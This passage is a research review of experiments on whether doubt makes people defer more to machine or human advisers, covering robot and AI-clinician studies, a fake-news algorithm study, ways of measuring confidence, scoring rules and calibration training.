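Confidence mattered even more. Participants switched from 61% of their right answers and 65% of their wrong ones when they were unsure, compared with 15% and 23% when they were sure. Feeling unsure raised the switch rate by more than 40 points, while being wrong raised it by only 4 to 8 points at the same confidence rating. Trial difficulty had no detectable effect in a model that included confidence. This is stronger evidence that felt doubt affects switching than a comparison of hard and easy questions would be.

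Low confidence increased switching by a similar amount with both partners. Sanchez and colleagues included an interaction between partner and confidence in their statistical model but report no significant result for it. They conclude that confidence and the partner's identity influenced switching independently.

The machine also made people slightly less confident before they saw its answer. They said they were sure on 59% of trials in the machine blocks and 63% in the human blocks, although their first answers were about equally accurate. This can explain only about 2 points of the 19-point difference in switching, because only an extra 4% of answers were unsure, and people switched unsure answers about 45 points more often than sure ones. The effect on confidence may depend on when researchers measure it. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert*, which studied judgments about sport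 at the 2024 Olympics, people were slightly more confident after receiving information labelled as AI than after information labelled as expert.

The dot experiment analysed only 14 people. The researchers recruited 21 but lost six to technical problems or trouble keeping their eyes still, and excluded one who always answered "sure". Hundreds of trials per person make the estimate of each person's switch rate more precise, but they don't show how much people in general differ. If the extra effect of doubt with a machine varied between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment with 14 people would reliably detect the interaction only if it averaged about 16 points or more. The researchers also modelled the effects of confidence and the partner's identity as the same for everyone, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. Because participants could only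 answer "sure" or "not sure", the experiment could not show whether the machine had a special advantage at moderate confidence.

Both partners were also much better at the task than the participants, averaging 90% accuracy, while participants got 76% of their first answers right. Participants' final accuracy was 87% with the machine and 82% with the human, so they would have done better by always accepting either partner's answer. Those who assumed that another participant would be about as good as they were had less reason to switch to the human's answer. Given that belief, deferring more to the machine was sensible, even though the belief was wrong. The experiment does not show what people would do with partners who were worse than they were.

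Confidence may also play a similar role in seeking advice from people and from AI. Baines and colleagues cite studies in which overconfident people sought less advice from both.

### Robots, computers and people

A preference for one machine over a human adviser may not extend to another machine. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, compared three groups of 25 people whose supposed partner was a human, a humanoid robot or a computer. In each of 66 trials, participants saw two dots flash in sequence, then touched a screen to mark a third dot that reproduced the distance between them. After seeing the partner's estimate, they could choose any final position between their own answer and the partner's.

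The same algorithm produced the partner's estimates in all three groups. Its average error was about 10% of the distance, roughly half the participants' error, but participants received no feedback on anyone's accuracy. They could not see their partner during the task, but those with a robot partner had met it beforehand. It had greeted them, followed their faces with its gaze and pointed at a tablet as if ready to begin.

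People moved on average 35% of the way towards the robot's estimates, 26% of the way towards the computer's and 23% of the way towards the human's. The robot had significantly more influence than either of the others, but the computer and the human did not differ significantly. A general preference for machines should have increased the computer's influence too. Only the robot group had been introduced to its partner, which may have contributed to the robot's advantage. The data also came from two earlier studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although their skill at the task was similar.

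The gap between the robot's influence and the human's shrank from about 15 percentage points at the beginning to about 9 at the end, mainly because people gave more weight to the human as the task went on. They also gave more weight to the computer. The robot's influence declined slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. People evidently began with higher expectations of the robot, and those expectations mattered less as people saw more of their partner's answers.

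Those expectations may also have affected how people interpreted disagreement. Among people whose first estimate was far from their partner's, the robot had much more influence than the human over the whole task. Among those whose first estimate was closer, the difference was about half as large and not statistically significant. Zonca and colleagues suggest that a large disagreement made people doubt themselves when the partner was a robot, but doubt the partner when it was human. But this analysis split each group of 25 in half, and the researchers did not ask people how much they doubted themselves.

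The "uncertainty" in the study's title refers to not knowing how competent a partner is. The researchers did not measure confidence in each estimate, so they could not test whether doubt about an answer increased the robot's influence more than the human's.

At the end, participants rated their own accuracy and their partner's from 1 to 10. People who rated themselves further above the robot or the computer had followed it less. This relationship did not appear with the human partner, and the difference between human and machine partners was statistically significant. This is some evidence that beliefs about one's own ability matter more when the adviser is a machine. But these beliefs are closer to general self-confidence than to confidence in a particular decision, and people may have based their ratings partly on how much they had followed the partner.

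Zonca and colleagues attribute the result to normative influence. Participants believed that their partner would see their final answers, so some may have moved towards a human's estimate out of politeness even when they thought it was poor. If so, social pressure weakens the link between self-doubt and deference when the adviser is human. The link could then be stronger for machines even if doubt did not make machines especially appealing.

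### Mixed groups of human and AI advisers

In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to play an assistant physician deciding whether a patient had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. In each of 52 cases, participants learned of a symptom that pointed to the right disease two-thirds of the time. They also saw diagnoses from one to three human or AI clinicians, each right two-thirds of the time.

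Every clue was equally reliable, and by Bayes' rule each one doubles the odds of the disease it points to. Two clues for appendicitis and one against it therefore make appendicitis 67% likely, while three for and one against make it 80% likely.

Participants became more confident in the likelier disease as the evidence for it grew, and the share of advisers that were AI did not detectably change this trend. Zhong and colleagues conclude that humans and AI systems had equivalent informational influence. But their test could rule out only a large difference, and the range of plausible differences nearly reached the limit they had set for equivalence.

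A second analysis estimated how heavily participants weighted each clue, where 1 is the correct weight under Bayes' rule. They gave the symptom a weight of 1.41, a human diagnosis 1.00 and an AI diagnosis 0.87. They treated the symptom as if it were right 73% of the time and the AI as if it were right 65% of the time, although both were right 67% of the time. Their preference for human over AI advice was statistically significant but small.

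Zhong and colleagues attribute the extra weight on human advice to normative influence. That label is questionable because the clinicians were imaginary and participants had no one's approval to gain. Participants may instead have doubted that the AI was as accurate as the instructions claimed. The researchers acknowledge that participants might have considered the human advice more informative.

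The experiment also shows how the preference for humans varied with the strength of the evidence. The table gives the share of choices that followed the symptom when a human supported it and when an AI did.

| Probability of the disease the symptom pointed to | Humans supported the symptom | AI supported the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 57% |
| 67% | 87% | 81% |
| 80% | 91% | 85% |
| 89% | 89% | 89% |

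In the 50% cases, one human supported the symptom against two AI clinicians, or one AI supported it against two humans. The human advantage was largest here, at 12 points, the opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty especially favoured machines. But measured in odds, it was about the same at 50%, 67% and 80%. It disappeared only at 89%, where no adviser disagreed and most people followed the symptom anyway. The results give no good evidence that uncertainty favours either kind of adviser.

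In a second experiment, 50 people saw advisers whose accuracy varied from case to case and was displayed each time. This time, participants gave human and AI advice the same weight, about 0.30. They also followed a majority of three advisers equally often whether it was human or AI. They did so about 75% of the time when the majority was more accurate than the lone dissenter and about 32% of the time when it was less accurate. Displaying the accuracy figures may have drawn attention away from who was giving the advice, although the cases were also more complicated, and participants gave all the evidence too little weight.

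Participants in both experiments saw the symptom and the advice before giving an answer. The uncertainty therefore came from the case, and the experiments do not show whether people who privately doubted their own answer would prefer a human or an AI to correct it.

### Harder tasks

The best evidence that uncertainty increases deference to machines more than to people comes from experiments that varied task difficulty. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three preregistered online experiments with counting tasks. As the tasks became harder, people relied more on advice from an algorithm relative to advice from a crowd of peers. The result held after the researchers controlled for the quality of the advice and for participants' accuracy and skill with numbers, and it held whether people saw one source of advice or both. People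 discounted inaccurate advice more strongly when it was labelled as algorithmic.

This result supports the idea that uncertainty increases deference to machines more than to people, but it does not explain why people turned to the algorithm. Someone who sees a photograph too crowded to count may doubt their own estimate and also doubt that other people could do better. They would then favour the algorithm because the task made human advice look worse. Two people equally unsure of their own answers could differ in how much they favour the algorithm if only one of them thinks other people will struggle too.

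Experiments on how people judge others' confidence suggest that many think machines cope better than people as tasks get harder. In the first experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, 113 participants watched another person and a robot look for a faint striped pattern in visual noise, and estimated how confident each was. The person and the robot performed equally well, but participants put the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46. As the pattern became harder to see, participants thought both became less confident, but the decline was only about half as steep for the robot. Two more experiments also found that difficulty affected perceived confidence less when the agent was a machine.

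People can see an algorithm as more confident because they believe it is more accurate. In another experiment in the same paper, 57 people first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The algorithms then performed equally well, but people still judged the one with the better record to be about 4 points more confident.

The paper's advice experiment comes closer to testing deference. Its 52 participants looked for the striped pattern themselves, and the algorithm and the person who advised them were equally accurate. When the advice contradicted their first choice, the odds of switching were nearly four times as high with the algorithm. At that ratio, someone who switched 20% of the time for a person would switch about half the time for the algorithm. But the paper reports the effects of difficulty and adviser separately, and does not test whether difficulty increased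 switching more for the algorithm. Participants also did not rate their own confidence. The experiment is good evidence that people preferred the algorithm on this task, but it does not show whether doubt strengthened that preference.

### Counting dots and interpreting pictures

Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022), in *Social influences in the digital era*, found that whether uncertain people preferred machines depended on the kind of task, which suggests that uncertainty alone does not explain the preference. In their first study, 156 people had seven seconds to estimate the number of white dots on a screen, which ranged from 138 to 288, too many to count in the time. Participants then saw two estimates, one attributed to an AI and the other to a human. One was 15% too high and the other 15% too low, and the researchers reversed the labels for half the participants so that neither source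 had better information.

On average, participants' answers were closer to the AI's estimates than to the human's, with a gap of 26% of the participant's own estimate compared with 31%. This difference was small, even though 121 of the 156 participants thought the AI was more accurate and only 21 thought the human was. The AI's advice still influenced participants after the researchers removed it. When participants estimated the same images again, those who had seen the AI guess too high had raised their estimates by an average of 35 dots since the start, compared with 16 for those who had seen it guess too low.

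The second study used pictures from Dixit, the card game in which Salomons and colleagues had found that people conformed to robots. Each picture came with two plausible descriptions, such as "serenity" and "freedom", one attributed to an AI and the other to a human. The 102 participants rated which description fitted better on an 11-point scale. This time they leaned towards the human's description, but only by about a quarter of a point from the midpoint. Because they gave no ratings before seeing the labels, the study measured which source they preferred but could not show whether they would give up an answer of their own.

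People had no clear answer in either task, yet they favoured the AI in one and the human in the other. This fits the idea that people turn to whichever adviser they think suits the task better. However, Riva and colleagues did not measure confidence, and the tasks differed in many ways besides whether they had a correct answer. The paper on confidence attributions offers a partial parallel. When people watched others identify emotions in faces, the usual tendency to see machines as more confident disappeared overall but did not reverse.

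### Quick answers from a group

The way advisers behave can also give humans an advantage. In *Hard to Resist Quicker Decisions*, Lei, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied conformity in mixed groups of humans and robots. Across three studies, people conformed more when the group answered quickly than when it answered slowly. Quick answers had a stronger effect when they came from humans, which Lei and colleagues attribute to differences in how confident the members seemed.

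In experiments on perceived confidence, speed did not matter less when the adviser was a robot. Observers in the experiment with the striped pattern treated a quick answer as a slightly stronger sign of confidence when it came from the robot. This conflicts with the idea that a quick answer suggests knowledge in a person but not in a robot, which may always be fast. The conflict may arise because those observers watched one agent at a time and had no group to agree with. In either case, the result concerns the adviser's apparent confidence, so a comparison of human and machine advisers needs to match their speed as well as their accuracy. Zonca and colleagues made the robot and the computer respond more slowly than the human for realism, but told participants that the delays were arbitrary.

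### How well does "machines" fit the hypothesis?

Present evidence better supports the hypothesis that uncertainty increases deference to advisers in general than the hypothesis that it does so especially for machines. Of these experiments, only the one by Sanchez and colleagues measured people's confidence in each answer before giving them advice and included both human and machine advisers. It found that doubt increased deference to both by a similar amount, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate extra effect for machines. The counting experiments by Bogert and colleagues are a good reason to keep looking for that effect, especially on tasks where people expect software to do better than humans.

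A preference for machines is easier to demonstrate, but it doesn't extend to every machine or task. The computer in the distance task had no clear advantage over a human, and people slightly preferred human advice on diagnoses and on the meaning of pictures. People's beliefs about an adviser's competence explain this pattern better than whether the adviser is a machine.

An experiment could separate the effect of doubt from that of beliefs about competence by telling some participants that the machine also struggles with questions people find hard. If these participants still deferred more to the machine than to an equally accurate human when unsure, then doubt itself increases deference to machines more than to people. If the difference disappeared, it had come from a belief that difficulty affects machines less.

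## How should a person's certainty be measured?

An experiment on whether doubt makes people defer needs a good measure of doubt. Experimenters have to decide when to ask people how sure they are, whether to ask about a single answer or about their overall ability, which scale to use, and whether to pay for accurate ratings. Each of these choices can create a link between confidence and deference or hide one.

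### When to ask, and about what

People should rate their confidence after their first answer and before they see the advice. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments, people's initial confidence differed by 17 points between the answers they kept and those they later gave up. After the robot disagreed, that gap shrank to about 8 points in the first experiment and 5 in the second. An experimenter who had asked only at the end would have found a much weaker link between confidence and switching. For anyone who switched, the later rating also refers to a different answer.

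Small changes in the question can also affect whether a study finds a link between confidence and copying AI advice. In the event-planning experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, answers to "How confident are you in planning this event?" predicted how closely people copied the AI's plan, but answers to the more general question "How good do you think you are at planning events?" did not.

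### What the numbers on a scale mean

In a task with two options, a rating of 50% means guessing, and someone who thought their answer less likely than that to be right should have chosen the other one. A scale from 50% to 100% therefore covers every sensible first rating. A probability scale would have to start lower for the eight-option puzzles used by Cohen and colleagues, where a guess had a 12.5% chance of being right. If people rate their original answer again after advice, the scale also needs to include values below 50%, because they may now think that answer is probably wrong.

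A rating of 0 for "not at all confident" has no fixed meaning. One person may use it for a pure guess and another for an answer they now believe is a mistake. If 0 meant guessing and 100 meant certainty, the average rating of 55 in the first drone experiment would correspond to a 77.5% chance of being right, and people who were right 72% of the time would be slightly overconfident, not underconfident. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* recommends wording such as "75% confident I'm right" so that ratings can be compared with an objective standard. It also questions whether physicians can distinguish being "very confident" from being "extremely confident".

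A scale from 1 to 5 can be good enough to test whether confidence predicts switching, because the test depends only on the order of a person's ratings. To test the switching rule, researchers need to measure confidence as a probability, because the rule compares it with the accuracy the person expects from the machine.

A yes/no question loses a lot of information. People who are 55% sure and 75% sure might both answer "not sure", and people may differ in how certain they must be to answer "sure". More options help, but the gains shrink as options are added. In *How continuous is continuous enough?*, Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) had 3,434 junior high school students rate their career interests on scales ranging from five points to a continuous line. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than noise, improved more slowly beyond seven or eight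 options, although it was highest for the 101-point scale and the continuous line.

Confidence ratings may be less sensitive to the number of points on the scale than ratings of interests. *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship* found similar relationships between confidence and accuracy in memory experiments using scales with 4, 5, 20 and 100 points. However, coarse scales distort some statistics. In simulations in *New improved gamma*, a common measure of metacognitive sensitivity was much too high with a 6-point scale and still slightly too high with a 101-point scale.

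### Paying for honest ratings

Researchers sometimes pay people according to a quadratic scoring rule, which penalises the squared distance between a rating and what actually happened. *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms* describes a task that used this version:

points = 100 × [1 − (outcome − rating)²]

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the rating is a fraction, such as 0.8 for 80%. Suppose someone believes they have an 80% chance of being right. If they report 80%, they get 96 points when they are right and 36 when they are wrong, so they can expect 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 36 = 84 points on average. Any other rating earns less:

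| Reported confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average at a true belief of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84 | 64 | 80 |
| 70% | 91 | 51 | 83 |
| 80% | 96 | 36 | 84 |
| 90% | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 80 |

The same holds for every belief. If p is the person's true belief and r is the rating they report, the average is

100 × [1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²] = 100 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²]

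Only the last term depends on the rating, and it is zero when r equals p. But the penalty for a small lie is very small. A rating 10 percentage points away from p loses one point on average, and in the task above 5,000 points earned a dollar, so the lie would cost a fiftieth of a cent.

Honesty maximises average earnings, but someone who dislikes risk might still report 70%, which earns 51 points instead of 36 if they are wrong. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a version meant to remove this temptation, in which the points become percentage chances of winning a fixed prize of $8. Participants knew the exact probability that a computer had picked a red urn and only had to report it. When they could see how each report changed their chances, 41.5% of their reports were false, compared with 21.7% when they knew only that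 honest reports gave them the best chance of winning. Many of the extra false reports were too close to 50%. Participants may have liked giving up a small chance of winning in the likely case for a larger one in the unlikely case. In an advice experiment, ratings squeezed towards 50% would vary less, which could hide a link between confidence and switching.

In *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014) found a different distortion when 113 students in Paris judged which of two circles held more dots. Students who chose from a menu of quadratic payments gave ratings equivalent to 50% or 100% almost two-thirds of the time, about twice as often as students who used other methods. Unpaid ratings were also distorted, because the scale started at 75 and a large share of the ratings stayed there.

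A third group used a method called matching probability. Each student held a ticket that paid out if their answer was right, and stated the lowest chance of winning they would accept in exchange for it. The computer then drew a chance at random. If it was higher than the stated figure, the student swapped the ticket for a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise, they kept the ticket. A student who is 80% sure but says 60% may have to swap the ticket for a 70% lottery. If the student says 90%, they may keep the ticket when an 85% lottery was available. Saying 80% avoids both mistakes, whatever the student's attitude to risk.

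Massoni and colleagues used students' performance to predict what their confidence ratings should be. Matching probability gave the ratings closest to those predictions, although on some measures it was not significantly better than simply asking students how confident they were. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon also compared paid methods with simple questions online, and reported in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* that the complex payments did not always produce better data. Unpaid ratings are therefore not a reason to dismiss an experiment.

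### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose Greta and Henry each answer the same five questions, and each gets the first three right.

| Answer | Greta's confidence | Henry's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 95% |
| Right | 60% | 95% |
| Right | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong | 60% | 80% |

Greta is perfectly calibrated, since she says 60% and is right 60% of the time, but her ratings don't show which answers are wrong. Henry is badly overconfident, with an average rating of 88%, but his metacognitive sensitivity is perfect because he always rates his right answers higher than his wrong ones. One way to measure sensitivity is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see how often the right one has the higher rating, counting a tie as half. Greta scores 50%, which is chance, and Henry scores 100%. The students in Massoni and colleagues' study averaged about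 66%. They were also overconfident, and when they reported 100% they were right 86.9% of the time.

If Greta and Henry both believe that a machine is 85% accurate and follow the switching rule, Greta will switch whenever it disagrees with her, while Henry will give up only his two wrong answers. If they believe it is 75% accurate, Greta will still switch every time it disagrees, but Henry will never switch. In the second case, an experimenter would see no link between confidence and switching for either person, even though Henry's ratings perfectly separate his right answers from his wrong ones.

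Poor sensitivity doesn't hide the link in the same way. A person whose doubts are unrelated to their mistakes can still switch whenever they feel doubtful, but doing so won't make them more accurate.

### Differences between people and between decisions

When more confident people also defer more, pooling everyone's answers can reverse the link between confidence and deference that holds within each person. In this invented example, Ivan and Julia each disagree with a machine 20 times. The table shows how often each of them switched to its answer at each confidence rating.

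| | Rated 50 | Rated 70 | Rated 90 | All ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | none given | 30% |
| Julia | none given | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 70% |
| Both together | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

Ivan and Julia both switch less often when they are more confident, but the pooled switching rates in the bottom row rise with confidence. Someone who saw only the pooled rates might conclude that confidence increases deference, which is false for both people.

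The remedy is to compare each rating with that person's own average. Ivan averages 60 and Julia 80, and each gave half their ratings 10 points below their average and half 10 points above it. Together they switched on 60% of the answers they rated below their own average and 40% of those they rated above it.

*Humans and Algorithms Detecting Fake News* (Snijders, Conijn and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to real data. In a laboratory in Eindhoven, 110 people judged 1,610 news stories, usually 15 each. They said whether each story was real or fake and rated their confidence from 1 ("it's a guess") to 5 ("I'm almost completely certain"). They could then ask for an algorithm's verdict and change their answer before learning the truth. People's first answers were right 64% of the time and the algorithm's verdicts 67%.

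People were much less likely to follow the algorithm's advice when they felt more confident than usual. Each point of confidence above a person's own average multiplied the odds of following the advice by 0.43 (coefficient −0.843, p < 0.001). Starting from the overall rate of 41%, one more point of confidence would lower the chance of following the advice to about 23%, and one point less would raise it to about 62%.

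People who were more confident on average followed the algorithm about as often as everyone else. Each extra point of average confidence multiplied the odds of following it by 0.91, which was not a significant effect (p = 0.57). Based on the p-value, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.64 to 1.27. The study therefore rules out an effect of average confidence as strong as the effect of confidence between decisions, but not a moderate one.

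Snijders and colleagues may also have missed some of the difference between people, because they had to leave out the 302 stories on which people did not ask for advice. More confident people tended to ask less often, although this result was borderline (p = 0.07). If they skipped advice they would have rejected, the remaining cases make them look more willing to follow advice than they were.

When Snijders and colleagues used the raw ratings, without separating differences between people from differences between one person's decisions, the odds ratio was 0.51. That figure mixes the strong relationship within each person with the weak one between people. Cohen and colleagues' figure of 0.58 is also a mixture, so the relationship within each person may well have been stronger in their study.

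The fake-news study helps explain why experiments seem to conflict. Most of the experiments that found no link could only compare people with each other, and differences between people were weak or absent in that study. They are not always weak, however. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, self-rated financial experts accepted far less advice than other people.

### How the analysis can mislead

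Some researchers measure reliance by the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of all decisions that match the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis found it in eight of the studies they reviewed, often alongside the switch rate. In the fake-news study, 53% of answers matched the algorithm's verdict before people saw it, and 71% matched afterward. When people initially disagreed with the algorithm, they switched to its answer only 43% of the time.

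Agreement is especially misleading when researchers relate it to confidence. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on a two-option task, and a person is right on 90% of their sure answers and 55% of their unsure ones. If their errors are independent, the person will agree with the AI on 74% of sure answers and 53% of unsure ones before seeing its advice. If they then switch to the AI's answer in 20% of the sure disagreements and 60% of the unsure ones, agreement will rise to 79% for sure answers and 81% for unsure ones. Final agreement would barely differ between the two, even though the person switched three times as often when unsure.

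Analysing only disagreements solves this problem but creates another. In the same example, the AI is right in 77% of the disagreements over unsure answers and 31% of those over sure answers. A person who could recognise good advice would therefore switch more on unsure answers, even if they ignored their own doubts. Researchers can address this by controlling for whether the person and the AI were right, as Cohen and colleagues did, or by randomising whether the advice is right.

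Splitting confidence into high and low is also risky. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) counts a decision as confident if its rating is above the median for the whole sample. For Ivan and Julia, that median is 70. The high group would contain only Julia's answers rated 90, with a switch rate of 60%. The low group's rate would be 47%, so the split would reproduce the false conclusion. Splitting also adds noise. Yang and colleagues cite simulations in which splitting scores in two cut the scores' reliability from 0.80 to 0.50, which would shrink a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.24.

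People also change their minds without advice, probably more often when they are unsure. Suppose that when people see a question again, they change 15% of their unsure answers and 5% of their sure ones. If they change 25% and 15% after a machine disagrees, the machine has added 10 percentage points to each rate. The gap between unsure and sure answers is then entirely due to changes people would have made without advice.

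People sometimes change their answers even when the adviser agrees, which gives a rough idea of how often they would do so without advice. In the fake-news study, people abandoned 25 of the 690 answers that the algorithm had supported (3.6%). The participants tested by Sanchez and colleagues did so only once in the whole experiment. But agreement discourages people from changing their minds, so these figures are probably too low. Asking people some questions twice without advice gives a better baseline.

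If people never give a first answer, researchers can still estimate how often a group accepts advice by comparing its answers with those of people who received none. *Beyond AI advice* does this for some older datasets. If 40% of people without advice disagree with the AI on a case and 25% of people with advice do, the estimated acceptance rate is 15/40, or 37.5%. This method can't identify which individuals changed their minds, so it can't show whether they were the unsure ones.

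### Does asking for a rating change behaviour?

Asking people to judge their confidence while they are making a decision can make the decision less accurate. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, showed students two squares for 160 milliseconds and asked which held more dots. In one experiment, students who simply chose left or right were correct 79.2% of the time. When they had to choose between "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right", their accuracy fell to 71.3%. Rating their confidence after answering did not lower accuracy (79.8%). In another experiment, the four options did not lower accuracy when they appeared 4.5 seconds after the dots had vanished, which suggests that accuracy fell in the first experiment because students were judging the dots and their own confidence at the same time.

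Ratings given afterwards may still affect performance on reasoning problems, and *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* reports that most research on this effect has used such problems. The wording could be partly responsible. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, found that the word "confident" changed people's performance even in a rating unrelated to the task, and that removing the word from confidence ratings removed the effect. Asking "How likely is it that your answer is right?" may therefore be safer. Double and Birney also cite evidence that such ratings more easily harm people with little belief in their own ability, so asking could exaggerate differences between confident and unconfident people.

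These experiments measured accuracy, not willingness to take advice. Rating their confidence in an answer might make people stick to it, as writing answers down did in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, or it might draw their attention to doubts they would otherwise have ignored.

The way people give their answers could also affect whether they conform to robots. According to Volante (2020), earlier researchers had found that people conformed to robots when they could change a first answer, but not when they answered in turn, as Asch's subjects did. Volante compared the two procedures using arithmetic and line judgments. When people could change their answers, they conformed to humans on some tasks but did not conform to robots. In a second experiment, people conformed to robots but not to humans when the task was important. The procedure alone evidently does not explain why people conform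 to robots in only some experiments.

### Measuring doubt without asking

Researchers could avoid these side effects if they could detect doubt from people's behaviour or bodies. Sanchez and colleagues tracked participants' eyes as they watched the moving dots, and found that pupils widened faster before answers participants felt sure of. They then trained a statistical classifier on each person's data to tell "sure" from "not sure" trials, using equal numbers of both so that chance accuracy was 50%. With pupil changes, the classifier was right on at most 54% of trials. Its accuracy rose to 69% with response times instead, because people usually take longer over answers they doubt. Using both together did not improve on response times alone.

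Response times that classify 69% of answers correctly are still too inaccurate to replace a rating. If people switch away from 20% of their sure answers and 60% of their unsure ones, the gap is 40 points. Sorting the same answers by response time, with 31% of each kind misclassified, would shrink the gap to about 15 points. Sorting them by pupil changes would shrink it to about 3 points, which is too small for most experiments to detect. Response times are still useful as a check on ratings, and they may be the best available measure when asking for a rating would disrupt the task.

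### An adequate design

Participants first estimate how often the adviser is right. On each trial, they answer, rate how likely their answer is to be right, see the advice and answer again. With two options, the rating scale runs from 50% to 100% and starts with no value selected. The adviser disagrees on a random half of the trials, so that disagreement is no more common when people are wrong than when they are right. Forty such trials would give each person about 20 disagreements, compared with fewer than six in the fake-news study. On some further trials, people answer twice without advice. The experimenters pay for a randomly chosen answer or rating, so that first answers matter as much as final ones. They tell participants that honest ratings earn the most money, but don't show them the formula. A randomly chosen group gives no ratings, to test whether giving ratings changes how often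 people switch answers. If the question is about machines in particular, another group receives the same advice from a human.

The researchers decide on the analysis in advance. They use three measures to predict whether a person switches answers on trials where the adviser disagrees: the person's average confidence, how far each confidence rating is from that average, and the person's estimate of the adviser's accuracy. They let the effect of confidence differ from person to person, and subtract the answer changes people make without advice.

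## Does changing people's confidence change how much they defer?

People tend to defer more on answers they feel unsure of, but this does not show that doubt causes deference. Hard questions lower both confidence and accuracy, and they can also increase deference for reasons other than doubt. In the counting experiments by Bogert and colleagues, the shift towards the algorithm on harder questions remained after the researchers accounted for confidence. Unless the confidence ratings captured people's doubts poorly, something other than doubt contributed to that shift.

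The machine can also affect how confident people feel, as in Sanchez and colleagues' experiment. A proper test has to change people's confidence without changing their accuracy, the questions or the adviser, and then measure how often they switch answers.

### Changing the wording of a text

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which 121 people in the UK read short summaries of companies' earnings calls, where managers discuss results with analysts. For each of 20 companies, they predicted whether the share price would rise or fall, using a slider from −100 (fall) to 100 (rise). The researchers treated the distance from zero as confidence. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. The researchers randomly set the AI's stated accuracy to 51% or 80%.

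The researchers tested whether wording could shift people's confidence. They wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary, all with the same facts, and randomly chose which one each person read. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's prediction when it differed from their own.

| Confidence in first answer | AI's stated accuracy 51% | AI's stated accuracy 80% | Average |
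|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% | 23.2% |
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% | 42.3% |

People accepted the AI's prediction more often when they felt unsure, whatever its stated accuracy. The stated accuracy made a significant difference only when they felt confident. This does not fit the switching rule well, since raising it from 51% to 80% should matter a great deal to someone who is only 60% sure.

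The paper reports that shaping confidence could improve the performance of people working with AI by 47.6% in one scenario and 51.6% in another. These are hypothetical gains from an analysis that assumes perfect control over people's confidence, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. When the AI was right, people accepted its answer in 27.9% of disagreements if they felt confident and 41.2% if they felt unsure, a relative increase of 47.6%. When it was wrong, they accepted its answer in 43.2% of disagreements if they felt unsure and 20.9% if they felt confident, a relative decrease of 51.6%.

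The analysis assumes that confidence causes the difference in acceptance, so that people who were made unsure would behave like people who already felt unsure. To achieve both gains, a system would also need a way to identify when the AI was right, so that it could lower people's confidence in those cases and raise it in the others.

The percentages also describe changes in how often people accept advice, and the effect on accuracy would be much smaller. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 48 of 100 decisions. In 12 of these the person is confident and the AI is right, and in another 12 the person is unsure and the AI is wrong. Lowering confidence in the first 12 would correct about 1.6 mistakes, and raising it in the second 12 would prevent about 2.7. Even with perfect control over their confidence, the person would make only about four more correct decisions in 100.

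The wording shifted confidence only a little. People felt more confident after positive or negative summaries than after neutral ones, but the correlation between the strength of a summary's sentiment and confidence was only 0.22, so sentiment accounted for about 5% of the variation in confidence. The researchers also trained simple models to predict whether someone's confidence would be high or low, using information about the person and the text. The models were correct about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

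The paper does not report whether the wording changed how often people accepted advice. The researchers assigned the wording at random, so that comparison would be closer to a causal test than the scenario analysis. It would still be imperfect because enthusiastic wording might make an AI's prediction of a fall less believable without changing how sure people felt.

### Training people to judge their confidence

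In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's calibration instead of pushing their confidence up or down. Participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In a first study of 94 people, those with poorer calibration more often gave a wrong final answer, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Because this was only a correlation, the researchers next looked for a way to change calibration.

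An experiment with 241 people, who worked without AI, compared three methods of changing people's confidence with a control group. The first method asked people which facts might favour the opposite answer and why their own answer might be wrong. The second invited them to bet up to 10 coins on each answer, with 200 coins worth a dollar. The third gave them 20 extra questions with feedback on whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident, then showed them a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

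Considering the opposite answer, betting, and receiving feedback all improved accuracy. Considering the opposite and receiving feedback also improved calibration, but betting did not. People found considering the opposite more mentally demanding than the other two methods. The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people did in the two groups whose calibration improved.

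Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their main experiment, in which 117 people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. About half of them received the feedback training first. Training improved their calibration but did not significantly change how often they switched when the AI disagreed.

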